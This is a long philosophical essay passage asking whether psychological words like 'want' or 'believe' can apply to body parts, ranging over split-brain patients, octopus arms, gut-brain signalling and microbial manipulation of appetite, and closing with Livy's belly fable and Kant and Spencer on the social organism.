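In *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, Smit and Hacker (2014) say that the fallacy is strictly a misapplied word, not a piece of bad reasoning, and that they call it a fallacy only because it leads people into invalid arguments. In a passage that Glock quotes, they accept that we can't think or do anything else without a brain, but deny that the brain is an organ with which we do anything. Glock thinks this denial goes too far. He argues that we digest with our stomachs although we have no direct control over them,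 and that "my brain isn't working properly today" is no more a metaphor than the same remark about a stomach.

Bennett and Hacker also deny that they are behaviourists, or that they forbid scientists to introduce new concepts. They don't think that minds are beyond mechanical explanation, either. A clock keeps time by wholly mechanical means, but the cone-shaped pulley inside it does not keep time. An aeroplane flies, but its engines do not. These comparisons show that a part may lack a property of the whole, but they give less support to the claim that applying psychological words to a part is nonsense. "The engine flies" seems to be false rather than meaningless, since we know what it would be like for an engine to fly on its own, and some rockets are little more than engines.

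### Simpler versions of the same capacity

Dennett accepted that only human beings and things that behave like them can have beliefs. But he rejected the fourth step, because he thought parts of the brain do behave enough like people to justify an adjusted use of psychological words. A small child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor without fully understanding what a doctor is. Dennett thought part of a brain could likewise sort of believe something simple, such as that a door just ahead is open.

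An old worry about applying psychological words to parts of a person is that doing so explains nothing. If we explain how a man sees by supposing that a little man, or *homunculus*, looks at a picture inside his head, we still have to explain how the homunculus sees. Balderas Rosas (2014) recounts in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that Descartes warned his readers against imagining a second pair of eyes inside the brain. Dennett responded to the worry by allowing many homunculi, provided that each is much less capable than the person. This method is called *homuncular decomposition*.

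An office that puts five hundred patient files in alphabetical order can serve as an example.

1. We begin with the ability to be explained, which is that the office can sort files.
2. One clerk walks along the shelf. Wherever two neighbouring files are in the wrong order, she swaps them, and she keeps making new trips until she completes one without a swap. She needn't know the alphabet, because a second clerk tells her which of any two names comes first.
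3. The second clerk compares the first letters of the two names. If they match, he goes on to the next letters. He doesn't know the alphabet either, and asks a third clerk which of two letters comes earlier.
4. The third clerk has a card that gives each letter a number, and she reports which number is smaller.
5. A simple circuit can compare two numbers, so we can replace the third clerk with a circuit. The others also follow short fixed rules, and machines can take over from them too.

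The explanation would lead to a regress if some clerk had the ability we set out to explain, because we would then have to explain it again in her. But none of these clerks can sort files alone. Each has a simpler ability than the office has, and the series ends with a device that needs no understanding. Balderas Rosas stresses both requirements, and adds that non-psychological words gradually replace psychological ones as the parts get simpler.

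Bennett and Hacker accept the example of the child because she meets some of the ordinary criteria for belief. She can point to her father's office when asked where the doctor is, and if she sees the cat run under the sofa, she can toddle over and look for it. No part of a brain can point, toddle, or look puzzled when the cat isn't there. Bennett and Hacker also ask whether a part of a brain that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

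Glock turns this into a dilemma. If Dennett explains "sort of believes" with more psychological words, we still don't know what such words mean when he applies them to a part. If he says it means only that some process in the part helps cause the person's belief, the meaning is clear, but then the part has no belief of any kind.

Dennett could reply that the description of the second clerk is useful even after a machine has replaced him, because we can use it to explain what the machine contributes, and it would stay true if we built the machine from different materials. That is a good reason to keep the description, but "compares names" would be just as useful whether or not we took it to be a psychological phrase. The decomposition avoids the regress without settling whether the parts have beliefs. It also gives little support to the idea that a stomach has intentions, since the method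 works only if the parts have less of the ability than the person has.

### One equation for neurons and people

The philosopher Carrie Figdor went further than Dennett in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). She argued that when scientists write that neurons predict or that bacteria decide, they use these psychological words with their usual meaning, not in a weakened or metaphorical sense. On her view, scientists have discovered that more things have these capacities than anyone had thought. Part of her evidence is that the same mathematical model can fit both a whole animal and some of its cells.

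One of her examples, the temporal difference model of learning, grew out of work on how animals learn to expect rewards. In a simplified form, which leaves out the timing that gives the model its name,

new prediction = old prediction + *a* × (reward − old prediction).

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and *a* determines how quickly the animal learns. Suppose a light always comes before 8 drops of juice, the animal at first expects nothing, and *a* is one half. Over three trials the prediction rises to 4, 6 and then 7, while the error shrinks from 8 to 4 to 2. If the juice does not come on the next trial, the error is −7.

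Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded a similar pattern in monkeys' dopamine-releasing cells. The cells fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired at the light instead of the juice, and when the juice didn't come, their firing fell below its usual rate. Some researchers use the term "surprisal" for a mismatch between a predicted signal in the brain and the actual one, to avoid suggesting that a cell feels surprised. Figdor thinks they should simply say "surprise".

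Glock answers that the equation captures only a shared structure. Kepler's laws describe how planets move, but planets don't follow them deliberately. A surprised monkey may search for the missing juice, and a surprised person may complain or wonder whether the machine has broken, but a neuron does none of these things. If a shared equation were enough, he argues, it would be hard to deny that psychological words apply to almost any physical process.

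Figdor has a reasonable reply to part of this. Discoveries have often extended a word to things that once seemed to be of the wrong kind. Many people would once have found it absurd to call the sun a star, but astronomers who did so were still talking about stars. Whether "predict" is like "star" depends on a larger dispute about whether scientists can discover what a word applies to, or whether the rules for its use determine what it can apply to before any discovery. Glock holds the second view, but he doesn't defend it at length against the first.

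Her argument is stronger for some words, such as "predict", than for others, such as "intend". The simplest kind of predicting may involve little more than the equation describes. But intending involves deciding what to do, looking for ways to do it and giving up conflicting plans, and no quantity in the equation corresponds to any of these.

### The divided brain

Bennett and Hacker's view is easy to defend for the liver and the pancreas, because neither does anything that looks much like human behaviour, but it is harder to defend for a cerebral hemisphere. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. From the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested such patients. They briefly showed a picture to the left or right of where the patient was looking, so that the information went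 first to the opposite hemisphere. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hemisphere mainly controls the left hand. When a picture of a spoon appeared on the left, a patient might say he had seen nothing, while his left hand picked out a spoon from a set of hidden objects.

In the best-known test, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. When they asked the same patient what he wanted to be, he said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman. When they directed the question to his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" with lettered tiles.

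Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere didn't know what the right had seen, and so invented a reason for the left hand's choice. Bennett and Hacker reply that this only redescribes the strange behaviour in misleading terms. The cut fibres, together with the different functions of the two hemispheres, partly explain why abilities that normally go together no longer do. In their view, calling a hemisphere ignorant adds nothing to this explanation.

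But they still have to say whether the *man* saw the snow. His left hand suggests that he did, and his words suggest that he didn't. They could say that the ordinary criteria conflict, so neither answer is quite right. They make a similar point when they say that some of our psychological words would stop being usable in a world where smiles and scowls alternated for no reason. That answer would be consistent, but it would give up the simple claim that we can always ascribe the seeing to the person.

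Dennett and Figdor can say more easily that the right hemisphere recognised the snow. Their difficulty is explaining why we should ascribe this to the hemisphere, when an eye, an arm and much of the rest of the body also took part. The tiles are probably the best evidence for an intention that belongs to part of a person, but one short answer doesn't show that any part of the man had settled on a career and was planning for it.

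Later results make the division look less complete. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose hemispheres had been surgically separated. Wherever a shape appeared in their field of vision, the patients could report its presence and rough location, in words or with either hand. But they couldn't reliably say whether two shapes were the same if one was on the left and the other on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception without creating two conscious subjects. Gazzaniga and others replied that the hemispheres may cue each other through body movements, and that connections deeper in the brain survive the operation.

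If Pinto and colleagues are right, it is natural to say that one person saw both shapes but couldn't compare them, which fits Bennett and Hacker's view. If Gazzaniga is right, two systems may be cooperating so well that they look like one. They disagree about how information moves around a damaged brain, and researchers can settle that with further tests. Both groups of researchers seem to know what they are looking for, which counts against the claim that talk of a hemisphere's knowledge is nonsense.

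### A hand and eight arms

After damage to the corpus callosum or the inner surface of the frontal lobes, some people have one hand that performs complicated movements against their will. It may undo buttons the other hand has just fastened, or grasp a door handle and not let go. Sergio Della Sala, the neuropsychologist who helped name the *anarchic hand*, describes a woman whose left hand, to her dismay, took leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth. Patients know the hand is theirs, but they often say it has a mind of its own.

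Bennett and Hacker have to treat this as a figure of speech. The woman's hand moved without her intending it to, and she couldn't easily stop it. Dennett could say that a subsystem for grasping nearby objects is no longer inhibited as it normally is. That would better explain why the movements are so well organised, but the subsystem is in the brain, and the hand only responds to its signals. The movements also tend to depend on whatever is within reach. To show that something was pursuing a plan, we would want to see the hand prepare for a future opportunity, for instance by hiding a fork to use later.

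The case that a body part can act by itself is stronger for octopus arms. Roughly two-thirds of an octopus's 500 million or so neurons are in its arms. In 2001 German Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain and stimulated the arm. It extended by sending a bend towards its tip, much as an intact octopus's arm does when it reaches. Nir Nesher and colleagues later found that severed arms, which stay active for about an hour, grip most things they touch but not octopus skin. This probably helps to stop an octopus's arms from getting tangled.

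A severed octopus arm is a hard case for Bennett and Hacker because it senses, moves and responds selectively, a little like a simple animal. They could reply that the resemblance is too slight, but resemblance comes in degrees, so they would have to accept a blurred line between meaningful and meaningless uses of psychological words. Dennett would welcome that. He would still have to be cautious about saying that the arm wishes to avoid a tangle, since a chemical signal in the skin that blocks the suckers' grip would explain what Nesher and colleagues saw without any such wish.

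Intact octopuses don't always follow the same rule. They sometimes seized a severed arm by its skin, and were more likely to do so if it came from another octopus. In a separate experiment, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed that octopuses could learn to guide a single arm through a transparent maze to food they could see. The route passed out of the water, so the arm couldn't find the food by taste. In both cases the whole animal used information that the arm didn't have, and changed what the arm did.

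### Producing an intention and having one

Psychological words, then, seem to make sense sometimes when we apply them to a part. We can understand the claim that a hemisphere recognised a snowy scene, and we know roughly what evidence would count against it. But none of these cases supports the common inference that a part has an intention because it helps to produce it.

In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeons applied a weak current to parts of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients said they wanted to move a hand or a foot, or to talk. With a stronger current, some believed they had moved, although their muscles had been still. Stimulating an area further forward made patients' limbs move, but they denied having moved.

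The parietal cortex clearly helped produce the wish to move. But the wish was the patient's, and a patient who wants to move her foot can decide to keep it still because a surgeon is operating on her. Glock makes a similar point about running, which we do with our legs, although the legs do not run on their own. If helping to produce an intention were enough for having one, we would have to ascribe the patient's wish to the electrode too.

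## The gut and the brain: who wants the food?

People credit the gut with wants more readily than any other organ, and scientists sometimes write this way too. *Decoding the Gut–Fat–Heart Axis* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls the gut a "hidden mastermind" of the body's fats and its microbes an "invisible manipulator". The gut is a more promising candidate for having wants than the pancreas or the liver. It has a large network of neurons, can do much of its work without the brain, and sends signals that affect what animals choose to eat. It also contains trillions of bacteria, which can pass on their genes even if their host has no children.

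### A nervous system in the gut wall

The gut's own network of neurons is called the *enteric nervous system*. According to *The Aging Enteric Nervous System*, it extends from the upper gullet to the anus and can function independently of the brain and spinal cord. Most of it lies in two sheets. The one between the gut's two layers of muscle mainly controls movement, and the one nearer the lining controls secretion, absorption and local blood flow (Procopciuc, Hangan and colleagues, 2026, *The Tryptophan–Kynurenine Pathway as a Key Mediator of the Gut–Brain Axis*).

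The network moves food along roughly as follows:

1. A lump of food stretches the gut wall and presses on its lining.
2. Sensory neurons in the wall respond to the stretch and pressure.
3. They activate other neurons, which carry signals a short way up and down the gut.
4. Just above the lump, motor neurons make the muscle contract. Just below it, different motor neurons make the muscle relax.
5. The lump moves down and stretches the next part of the wall, and the cycle starts again.

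None of these steps needs the brain. In 1899 William Bayliss and Ernest Starling cut the nerves linking a dog's intestine to the rest of its nervous system, and the muscle still contracted above a lump and relaxed below it. A piece of guinea-pig colon in a warm bath will push a plastic pellet from one end to the other. The enteric neurons, however, are essential. Some children are born without them in the last part of the colon, a condition called Hirschsprung's disease. The muscle there does not relax, and the contents build up behind it until a surgeon removes the affected part.

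This reflex is goal-directed in the modest sense that a thermostat is. If a lump sticks, it keeps stretching the wall, so the contractions continue. But the goal is limited. The colon moves whatever arrives, even a plastic pellet, and nothing in the reflex would lead an animal to look for a meal. The gut's independence from the brain is therefore good evidence that it can regulate the movement of its contents, but no evidence that it wants to eat.

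In Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Your gut*, the neuroscientist Julia Kaltschmidt credits Michael Gershon with nicknaming the gut the "second brain" in 1996. Part of the nickname's appeal is the number of neurons in the gut, but published estimates differ by up to a factor of six. Alcock, Maley and Aktipis (2014), in *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?*, give 100 million for humans. *Mycotoxins and the Enteric Nervous System* gives 200 to 500 million for mammals, and Procopciuc and colleagues give 400 to 600 million for humans.

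The best-supported figure for the number of neurons in the human gut is probably 168 million, from *How big is the little brain in the gut?*, which reports the first comprehensive count. The researchers stained neurons in samples from the whole length of the gut and measured how densely they were packed. They took the dimensions of the human gut from earlier publications, so the total depends on the accuracy of those measurements. The density was similar in mice, which have about 2.6 million enteric neurons, so people seem to have more mainly because their guts are bigger.

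Even 600 million neurons would be less than 1% of the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. We can also tell little about what a network can do from how many neurons it has. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet the few people known to have been born without one can still make plans and carry them out, though often clumsily.

### Hormones and the vagus nerve

Signals from the gut reach the brain through the blood and nerves. *Enteroendocrine cells*, which are scattered through the gut's lining, release hormones. After a meal, some of these cells release GLP-1 (glucagon-like peptide-1) and PYY (peptide YY), both of which slow the passage of food and reduce appetite. GLP-1 also increases the release of insulin when blood glucose is high. Enteroendocrine cells also respond to bacterial products. Tassibekova, Zholdassova and colleagues (2025), in *More than Dysbiosis*,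 note that some of the cells have receptors for short-chain fatty acids, which bacteria produce when they ferment fibre.

The vagus is the main nerve between the gut and the brain, and it also serves the heart and lungs. Procopciuc and colleagues report that about 80% of its fibres carry signals towards the brain and 20% carry signals away from it. The upward fibres end in a part of the brainstem called the nucleus of the solitary tract. Other pathways lead from there to regions involved in appetite, emotion and memory.

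These percentages are what we would expect if the vagus were largely a sensory nerve. They don't show that the gut gives the brain more orders than it receives, because a fibre that runs towards the brain need not carry an order. Nearly all the fibres in the optic nerve run that way too, and nobody infers that the eyes decide where a person should go. To find out what the signals in the vagus do, we need experiments that interrupt or imitate them.

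### How sugar in the intestine changes what a mouse drinks

In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (2020), Tan, Sisti and colleagues gave nine mice a choice between glucose and the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths that mice find equally attractive at first. Within 48 hours the mice were drinking almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice without working sweet taste receptors made the same switch, although they could not taste the difference.

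Mice also came to prefer a modified form of glucose that their bodies could not use for energy, but not fructose, which does supply energy. So the calories in glucose do not explain the preference for it. The relevant difference seems to be that a protein called SGLT1 carries glucose and the modified glucose into the cells lining the intestine, but does not carry fructose. The mechanism therefore responds to a certain kind of molecule, which in a mouse's normal diet is a fairly good sign of energy.

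Tan and colleagues traced the signal from the intestine to the brain. Glucose in the intestine activated about 4% of the vagal neurons they recorded (205 of 4,803), and these neurons connect to cells in the brainstem. When the researchers cut both vagus nerves, the brainstem cells stopped responding to glucose. In six other mice, they used a toxin to silence the brainstem cells that sugar activates. These mice still preferred both sugar and sweetener to water, but even after 48 hours they drank as much sweetener as sugar. By activating the circuit artificially, the researchers could make mice prefer something they had not preferred before.

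*The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) identified cells at the start of such a pathway. Some enteroendocrine cells, known as *neuropod cells*, form synapses with the vagus nerve, so they can activate it much faster than a hormone in the blood could. Sugar makes them release the chemical messenger glutamate, and sweetener makes them release another, ATP.

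To test whether these cells affect choice, the researchers bred mice whose neuropod cells stop signalling under green light. Ordinary optical fibres are rigid and pierce the intestine, so the team made a flexible one to deliver the light. After the mice had come to prefer sucrose (table sugar) to the sweetener sucralose, the team offered them both for an hour.

| Group | Number of mice | Preference for sucrose |
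|---|---|---|
| Control mice, green light on | 5 | 90.8% |
| Mice with silenced neuropod cells | 8 | 58.9% |
| Mice given an inactive solution in the intestine | 4 | 82.4% |
| The same mice, given drugs that block glutamate there | 4 | 44.0% |

A preference of 50% would mean the mice drank equal amounts of both. The groups were small, but silencing the cells and blocking their messenger had similar effects, which makes a chance result less likely.

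Silencing the cells did not change how much the mice drank in total, and they preferred sucrose again in later tests without the light. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the mice still preferred sugar while the cells were silenced but could not tell which drink contained it. Similarly, a man who likes red apples may pick green ones under a coloured lamp, although he still wants red ones. On this reading, the preference belongs to the mouse, and the cells supply information it needs to get what it prefers.

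As well as identifying sugar, the signals seem to help create the preference for it. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, mice with silenced brainstem cells never developed the preference. Li, Tan and colleagues (2022) found in *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* that fat in the intestine can create a preference by a similar route.

There are two reasons for caution. First, *Learning of food preferences* reports that animals in several studies still learned to prefer flavours that came with glucose even after surgeons had cut the vagus below the diaphragm. The vagus may therefore not be the only route, or the different tests may depend on different kinds of learning. Second, the experiments were on mice. Charles Zuker, in whose laboratory Tan worked, believes that people have essentially the same pathway, according to HHMI, the medical institute that supports the laboratory. But a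 2026 review, *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, warns that the rodent findings do not establish that these mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

### A bacterial protein that reduces eating

Many gut bacteria swim with a whip-like tail made of the protein flagellin. In 2025 Winston Liu and colleagues reported that flagellin in a mouse's colon reduces how much the mouse eats. The flagellin activates a receptor, TLR5, on cells that release the hormone PYY, which then acts on the vagus nerve.

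The researchers fasted mice overnight and then put flagellin into their colons. These mice ate less than mice that had not received it. Flagellin did not have this effect on mice without TLR5 in their PYY-releasing cells, and those mice ate more and gained more weight than ordinary mice. Flagellin also reduced eating in mice with no gut bacteria, so the effect did not depend on anything else that bacteria produce. Tassibekova and colleagues describe flagellin as activating vagal neurons directly, but Liu and colleagues found that it acted through the PYY-releasing cells and not on the nerve itself.

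Flagellin helps bacteria swim, and they would need it whether or not a mouse could detect it, so it would be a mistake to say that they are telling the mouse it has had enough. Biologists who study communication call something like flagellin a *cue*, meaning that an animal can learn something from it although it did not evolve for that purpose. The sound of a cat's footsteps is also a cue, because it can alert a mouse to the cat but did not evolve to do so.

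### Could microbes make us eat what suits them?

Some bacterial effects on appetite might be more than cues. Unlike the cells of an organ, gut bacteria can spread to other hosts, and they compete with one another. Alcock and colleagues argue that natural selection therefore favours bacteria that change what their host eats, sometimes in ways that harm the host. A strain that grows well on fat would benefit if its host ate more fat, even if this made the host ill.

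They suggest that microbes might do this by causing cravings for foods that the microbes grow on or that suppress their competitors, or by making the host feel bad until it eats something that helps the microbes. The mechanisms might include toxins, effects on the vagus nerve, and changes in taste receptors. Several kinds of gut bacteria also produce molecules that resemble the host's appetite hormones, which might be another mechanism.

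The evidence that microbes affect behaviour is much better than the evidence that they do so in order to be fed. In one study that Alcock and colleagues cite, people who craved chocolate had different microbial products in their urine from people who were indifferent to it, although both groups were eating the same diet. But years of eating chocolate might have changed the cravers' microbes. In another study, mice that had swallowed a strain of *Lactobacillus* swam for longer in a cylinder of water with no way out, unless the researchers had cut the vagus nerve. The extra swimming had no obvious benefit for the bacteria. Mice raised without microbes preferred sweet things more strongly than ordinary mice did, which is some evidence against the idea that people crave sugar because their microbes need it.

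The clearest example of a microbe affecting its own food supply is *Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron*, which feeds on sugars in the mucus of the gut and causes cells in the lining to secrete more of them. Alcock and colleagues call this a proof of principle, and it does show that a gut bacterium can get extra food by drawing on its host's resources. But the example doesn't involve behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a bacterium can also get food by making its host eat.

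One test they propose is to give an animal a microbe that specialises in an unusual food, such as seaweed, and see whether the animal starts to prefer that food. Another is to keep animals on a very simple diet. If specialised microbes cause cravings, the animals should come to prefer the food they have been eating. If nutrient shortages cause cravings, the animals should prefer new foods that contain the missing nutrients.

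### Why manipulation might not pay

Parasites can manipulate animals. *Microbiomes, plausible players or not in alteration of host behavior* (Biron, Bonhomme and colleagues, 2015) mentions hairworms, which grow inside crickets and make them jump into water, where the adult worms breed. A hairworm has few competitors inside its cricket, so it gets most of the benefit, whereas a gut bacterium would share any benefit with thousands of other strains in its host.

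In 2018 Katerina Johnson and Kevin Foster argued that this difference is a serious problem for the hypothesis. Making a substance that changes the host's behaviour uses resources. If the host then eats more sugar, every strain that lives on sugar benefits, including those that don't make the substance. Strains that put all their resources into growth should therefore replace the ones that make it.

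A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that two strains start in equal numbers and grow equally well on sugar, except that one spends 1% of its growth in each generation on a substance that makes the host crave sugar. Extra sugar speeds up both strains by the same factor, so it does not change the ratio between them. After *n* generations, the number of manipulators for each non-manipulator is

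0.99ⁿ.

*Healthy gut microbiomes are host-controllable microbiomes* (Bouchez, Liu and Rios Garza, 2025) uses four hours as a conservative estimate of a gut microbe's generation time. At that rate, the ratio falls to about one manipulator for every six non-manipulators after 30 days (180 generations), and to about one for every 400 after 100 days (600 generations). The size of the craving doesn't affect this result, because both strains benefit from it equally.

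The result of the calculation changes under different assumptions. If the strain would release the substance anyway as waste, using it to manipulate the host takes no extra resources. If the manipulators are the only microbes in the gut that can digest seaweed, they don't share the benefit of a seaweed craving with other microbes. Manipulation is also more likely to benefit a strain when few strains are competing, and Alcock and colleagues themselves predict that people with less varied gut microbes will have more cravings. So the argument does not rule manipulation out, but it gives us a reason to expect it only under special conditions.

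Johnson and Foster think that most effects of gut microbes on behaviour are by-products. Bacteria that ferment fibre release short-chain fatty acids as waste, and would do so even if no animal could detect the acids. Animals have evolved receptors for these acids, including some on the cells that release GLP-1 and PYY. The bacteria can therefore affect appetite even if selection never favoured them for doing so. Animals may also have come to depend on microbes that were always present. A mouse raised without them may then behave oddly even if microbes don't manipulate mice, much as a plant raised in the dark grows oddly although sunlight doesn't manipulate plants.

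A caption in the paper by Alcock and colleagues compares microbes to "microscopic puppetmasters". Bouchez and colleagues reply to this kind of image that "microbes are not our Geppetto", referring to the puppet-maker who carved Pinocchio. They think hosts have evolved to control their microbes, by means ranging from diarrhoea to the immune system, while microbes have evolved ways to escape that control. A host can control its microbes better if it can detect what they are doing. The flagellin result fits this idea well, since the mouse changes its eating when its body detects a bacterial protein.

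### Breeding microbes by the behaviour of their hosts

Experimenters can select gut microbes for their effects on behaviour. In *Selection and transmission of the gut microbiome alone can shift mammalian behavior*, Suzuki, Akbuğa-Schön and colleagues (2025) tried to make mice less active by selecting only their gut microbes. They put droppings from one female mouse into the cages of 16 young males raised without microbes. The young mice acquired her bacteria by eating some of the droppings. The researchers split them into two groups of eight.

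After two weeks, the researchers took droppings from the two mice in the first group that had travelled the shortest distance and gave the droppings to new microbe-free mice. In the second group, they chose the two donors at random. They did this for four rounds and ran the experiment four times, using 311 mice. The new mice in every round came from the same inbred strain and were not descendants of the donors, so selection could change the microbes but not the mice's genes.

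In the selected group, the median distance was 18.9% lower after three rounds than at the start, but only 9.8% lower after four. The decline after three rounds was statistically significant only when the researchers corrected for the mice's starting weights and for differences between batches. The randomly chosen group showed no such decline. The effect is modest, but further experiments support it. The less active mice tended to have more *Lactobacillus* and more indolelactic acid, which it makes. When the researchers gave other mice either the bacterium or the acid, they moved less in a ten-minute test. Neither treatment changed how much they ate.

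The experiment supports one assumption of the manipulation hypothesis, that microbes vary in their effects on behaviour and can pass those effects on to new hosts. But the hypothesis also needs a reason why microbes with a particular effect would leave more descendants in nature. In the experiment, they did so because the researchers chose to pass on the microbes of inactive mice. Similarly, farmers have bred cows that produce far more milk than a calf needs, which shows that milk production can respond to selection, but not that wild cattle were evolving to supply people with milk.

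The researchers also selected for low activity rather than eating, and they did not investigate whether the microbes benefited. They mainly wanted to know whether microbes could help mice adapt, as a second kind of inheritance alongside genes. If inactivity were useful to a mouse in a hot climate, and mothers passed the relevant microbes to their young, the mice and the microbes might both benefit, and nobody would call it manipulation.

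A more direct test of manipulation would put two strains into the same mice, identical except that only one makes the substance that supposedly causes a craving. The mice would have to eat more of the craved food, and the strain that makes the substance would have to leave more descendants as a result. Suzuki and colleagues did not set out to show this, and the studies that Alcock and colleagues review do not show it either.

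Such a result would still not show that the bacteria intended anything, because selection can produce it without a plan, as it does drug resistance in a tumour. We can say that a bacterium has an interest in what its host eats, but "interest" here means only what would help it leave descendants.

### What "my gut wants sugar" could mean

The signals that Tan and colleagues traced begin when sugar arrives in the intestine. They indicate that sugar is present, not that more is wanted. A man who says that his gut wants sugar before he has eaten any might mean that it is signalling something about sugar, but these signals would not have begun yet. They also occur in animals that are in no state to want sugar, since Buchanan and colleagues recorded vagal responses to it in mice under anaesthetic.

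He could also mean that his gut is causing his desire. This is more plausible, because earlier signals from his gut may have taught his brain to prefer foods that contain sugar. The experiments on mice support this causal role, and something similar probably happens in people. But the taste of biscuits, his habit of eating them in the evening and an advertisement he has just seen could also be causes, and an advertisement can cause a desire for sugar without wanting sugar itself.

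Perhaps he has read about microbes and means that the sugar would be good for them, but that may not be true of most of them. The small intestine absorbs most of the sugar in a couple of biscuits, while most gut bacteria live further down, in the colon, where fibre is more likely to reach them. Someone who eats onion soup because she likes the taste may be feeding her bacteria very well, although they had nothing to do with her choice. So a benefit to microbes is no evidence that they caused the desire, and whatever did cause it need not benefit.

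If he means that his gut intends to get sugar, the evidence doesn't support him. The man himself may well intend to get some. He finds no biscuits in the cupboard, remembers that the shop closes at ten and puts on his coat. If he then remembers that he must not eat before a blood test in the morning, he can stay at home. The enteric nervous system can move a biscuit along his intestine without help from his brain, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it can take account of facts like these.

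A fair translation of his remark would be "sugar I ate in the past, and the signals it set off in my gut, probably helped make me want sugar now". In this version, the gut influences what he wants, but he is still the one who wants it.

### Drugs that imitate a gut hormone

Drugs such as semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, activate the same receptors as GLP-1. In a 2017 trial, John Blundell and colleagues gave 30 adults with obesity weekly injections of semaglutide for 12 weeks and of a placebo for another 12, in random order. At the end of each period, the participants could eat as much as they liked during a day of test meals. They ate about 24% less on semaglutide. They also reported less hunger and fewer cravings, and had a weaker preference for fatty foods. Nausea is a common side effect of these drugs, but it probably doesn't explain the result, because the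 participants rated their nausea similarly at the end of both periods.

The trial shows that activating GLP-1 receptors can change what a person wants, not only how much she manages to eat. It does not show how much the gut's own GLP-1 affects appetite after an ordinary lunch, because natural GLP-1 breaks down within minutes, whereas semaglutide lasts for days and also acts on receptors in parts of the brain.

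Semaglutide changes the conditions in which she forms her desires, but it would be absurd to say that the drug wants her to eat less or has won an argument with her. If an injected molecule can do this without having a will, we do not need to suppose that there is a will behind a similar molecule from the intestine. She can still form intentions that go against the change. She may not feel hungry at midday but eat lunch anyway, because her doctor has told her to get enough protein.

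Some patients describe the constant thoughts of food they had before treatment as "food noise", as if somebody else had been talking. The experience of conflict is real, but both sides of it belonged to the patient, who wanted to eat and also wanted to stop thinking about food. The treatment imitates a signal that the gut sends after a meal, so it does not work by silencing a gut that was demanding one. The stomach also releases a hormone, ghrelin, which increases appetite and usually rises before meals. If each of these signals were the will of the gut, the gut would want the person to eat at lunchtime and to stop afterwards. It is simpler to say that the person was hungry before lunch and full after it.

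## Societies: where the comparison with a body holds and where it fails

In 494 BC, by the traditional date, many of Rome's common people, the plebeians, left the city in protest at how the ruling patricians treated them. Livy writes in *Ab urbe condita*, his history of Rome, that the senate sent Menenius Agrippa, who came from a plebeian family, to persuade them to return. He told them a fable about a time when each part of the body had its own will and voice. The other parts resented the belly because they did all the work while it seemed only to enjoy the food, so they agreed to starve it. The hands stopped carrying food to the mouth, the mouth refused it and the teeth would not chew. Soon the whole body was wasting away, and the other parts realised that the belly had been feeding them too, through the blood.

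As the fable suggests, people who seem idle may be doing something that everyone in a society depends on. But to persuade the plebeians to accept their place, Menenius also needed the patricians to share things out equally, as the belly in the story does with nourishment. The belly could hardly do otherwise, but the plebeians disputed that the patricians shared anything equally. In Plutarch, they complain that the rich had long ago driven them from the city, and that Rome offered them only air, water and a place to be buried, which they could find anywhere in Italy, and the chance to be wounded or killed defending the rich.

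To make the comparison work, Menenius also had to give the hands and teeth a grievance. Real hands have no complaint against the stomach, so nobody needs to talk them out of one. Menenius could ask his listeners to behave like parts of a body only because, unlike real hands, they could be persuaded.

Livy says the fable won the plebeians over, but they also obtained terms. They would have their own magistrates, the tribunes, who could protect them against the consuls, Rome's chief magistrates. No patrician could be a tribune. This settlement fits the plebeians' view of the quarrel better than it fits the fable, since hands need no protection from the stomach. Bayona (2024), in *No Leg to Stand on*, suggests that the fable's limited applicability is a challenge to Livy's readers to avoid drawing simple lessons from his history.

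### Kant and Spencer on the social body

Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), described a living thing as one in which every part is both an end and a means. A tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so stripping them off repeatedly will kill it. In a watch, by contrast, one wheel moves another but does not make or repair it. In a footnote, Kant applied the idea to politics. A great people had recently remade itself as a state (his translator suggests the United States, though he may have meant France), and writers had begun to speak of the state's "organisation". Kant thought the word fitting, because each member of such a whole should be an end as well as a means.

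However, being an end must involve more for a citizen than for a leaf. A leaf is an end in the sense that the rest of the tree maintains it. A slave whose master feeds him so that he can keep working is in much the same position, since his work supports the household and the household keeps him alive. But the slave has aims of his own, which the master ignores, while a leaf has no aims. We therefore can't learn from the biology of trees how a state should treat its members, although the comparison is a memorable way to express the idea that it should treat them as ends, if we have some other reason to believe that.

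The philosopher Herbert Spencer took the comparison further in *The Social Organism* (1860), which began by criticising earlier versions. Plato had matched the classes of his ideal state to the faculties of the mind, while Thomas Hobbes had matched magistrates to joints, and reward and punishment to nerves. Spencer objected that a society's nerves would have to be some class of people. He also thought both men were wrong to treat a society as something people deliberately put together. People had divided up the work little by little as each tried to make a living, without anyone ordering Lancashire to make cotton or Staffordshire to make pottery.

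Spencer listed four ways in which societies resemble organisms:

- they start small and grow;
- their structure becomes more complex as they grow;
- their parts come to depend on one another, until none could survive without the rest;
- the whole outlives its members, who die and are replaced.

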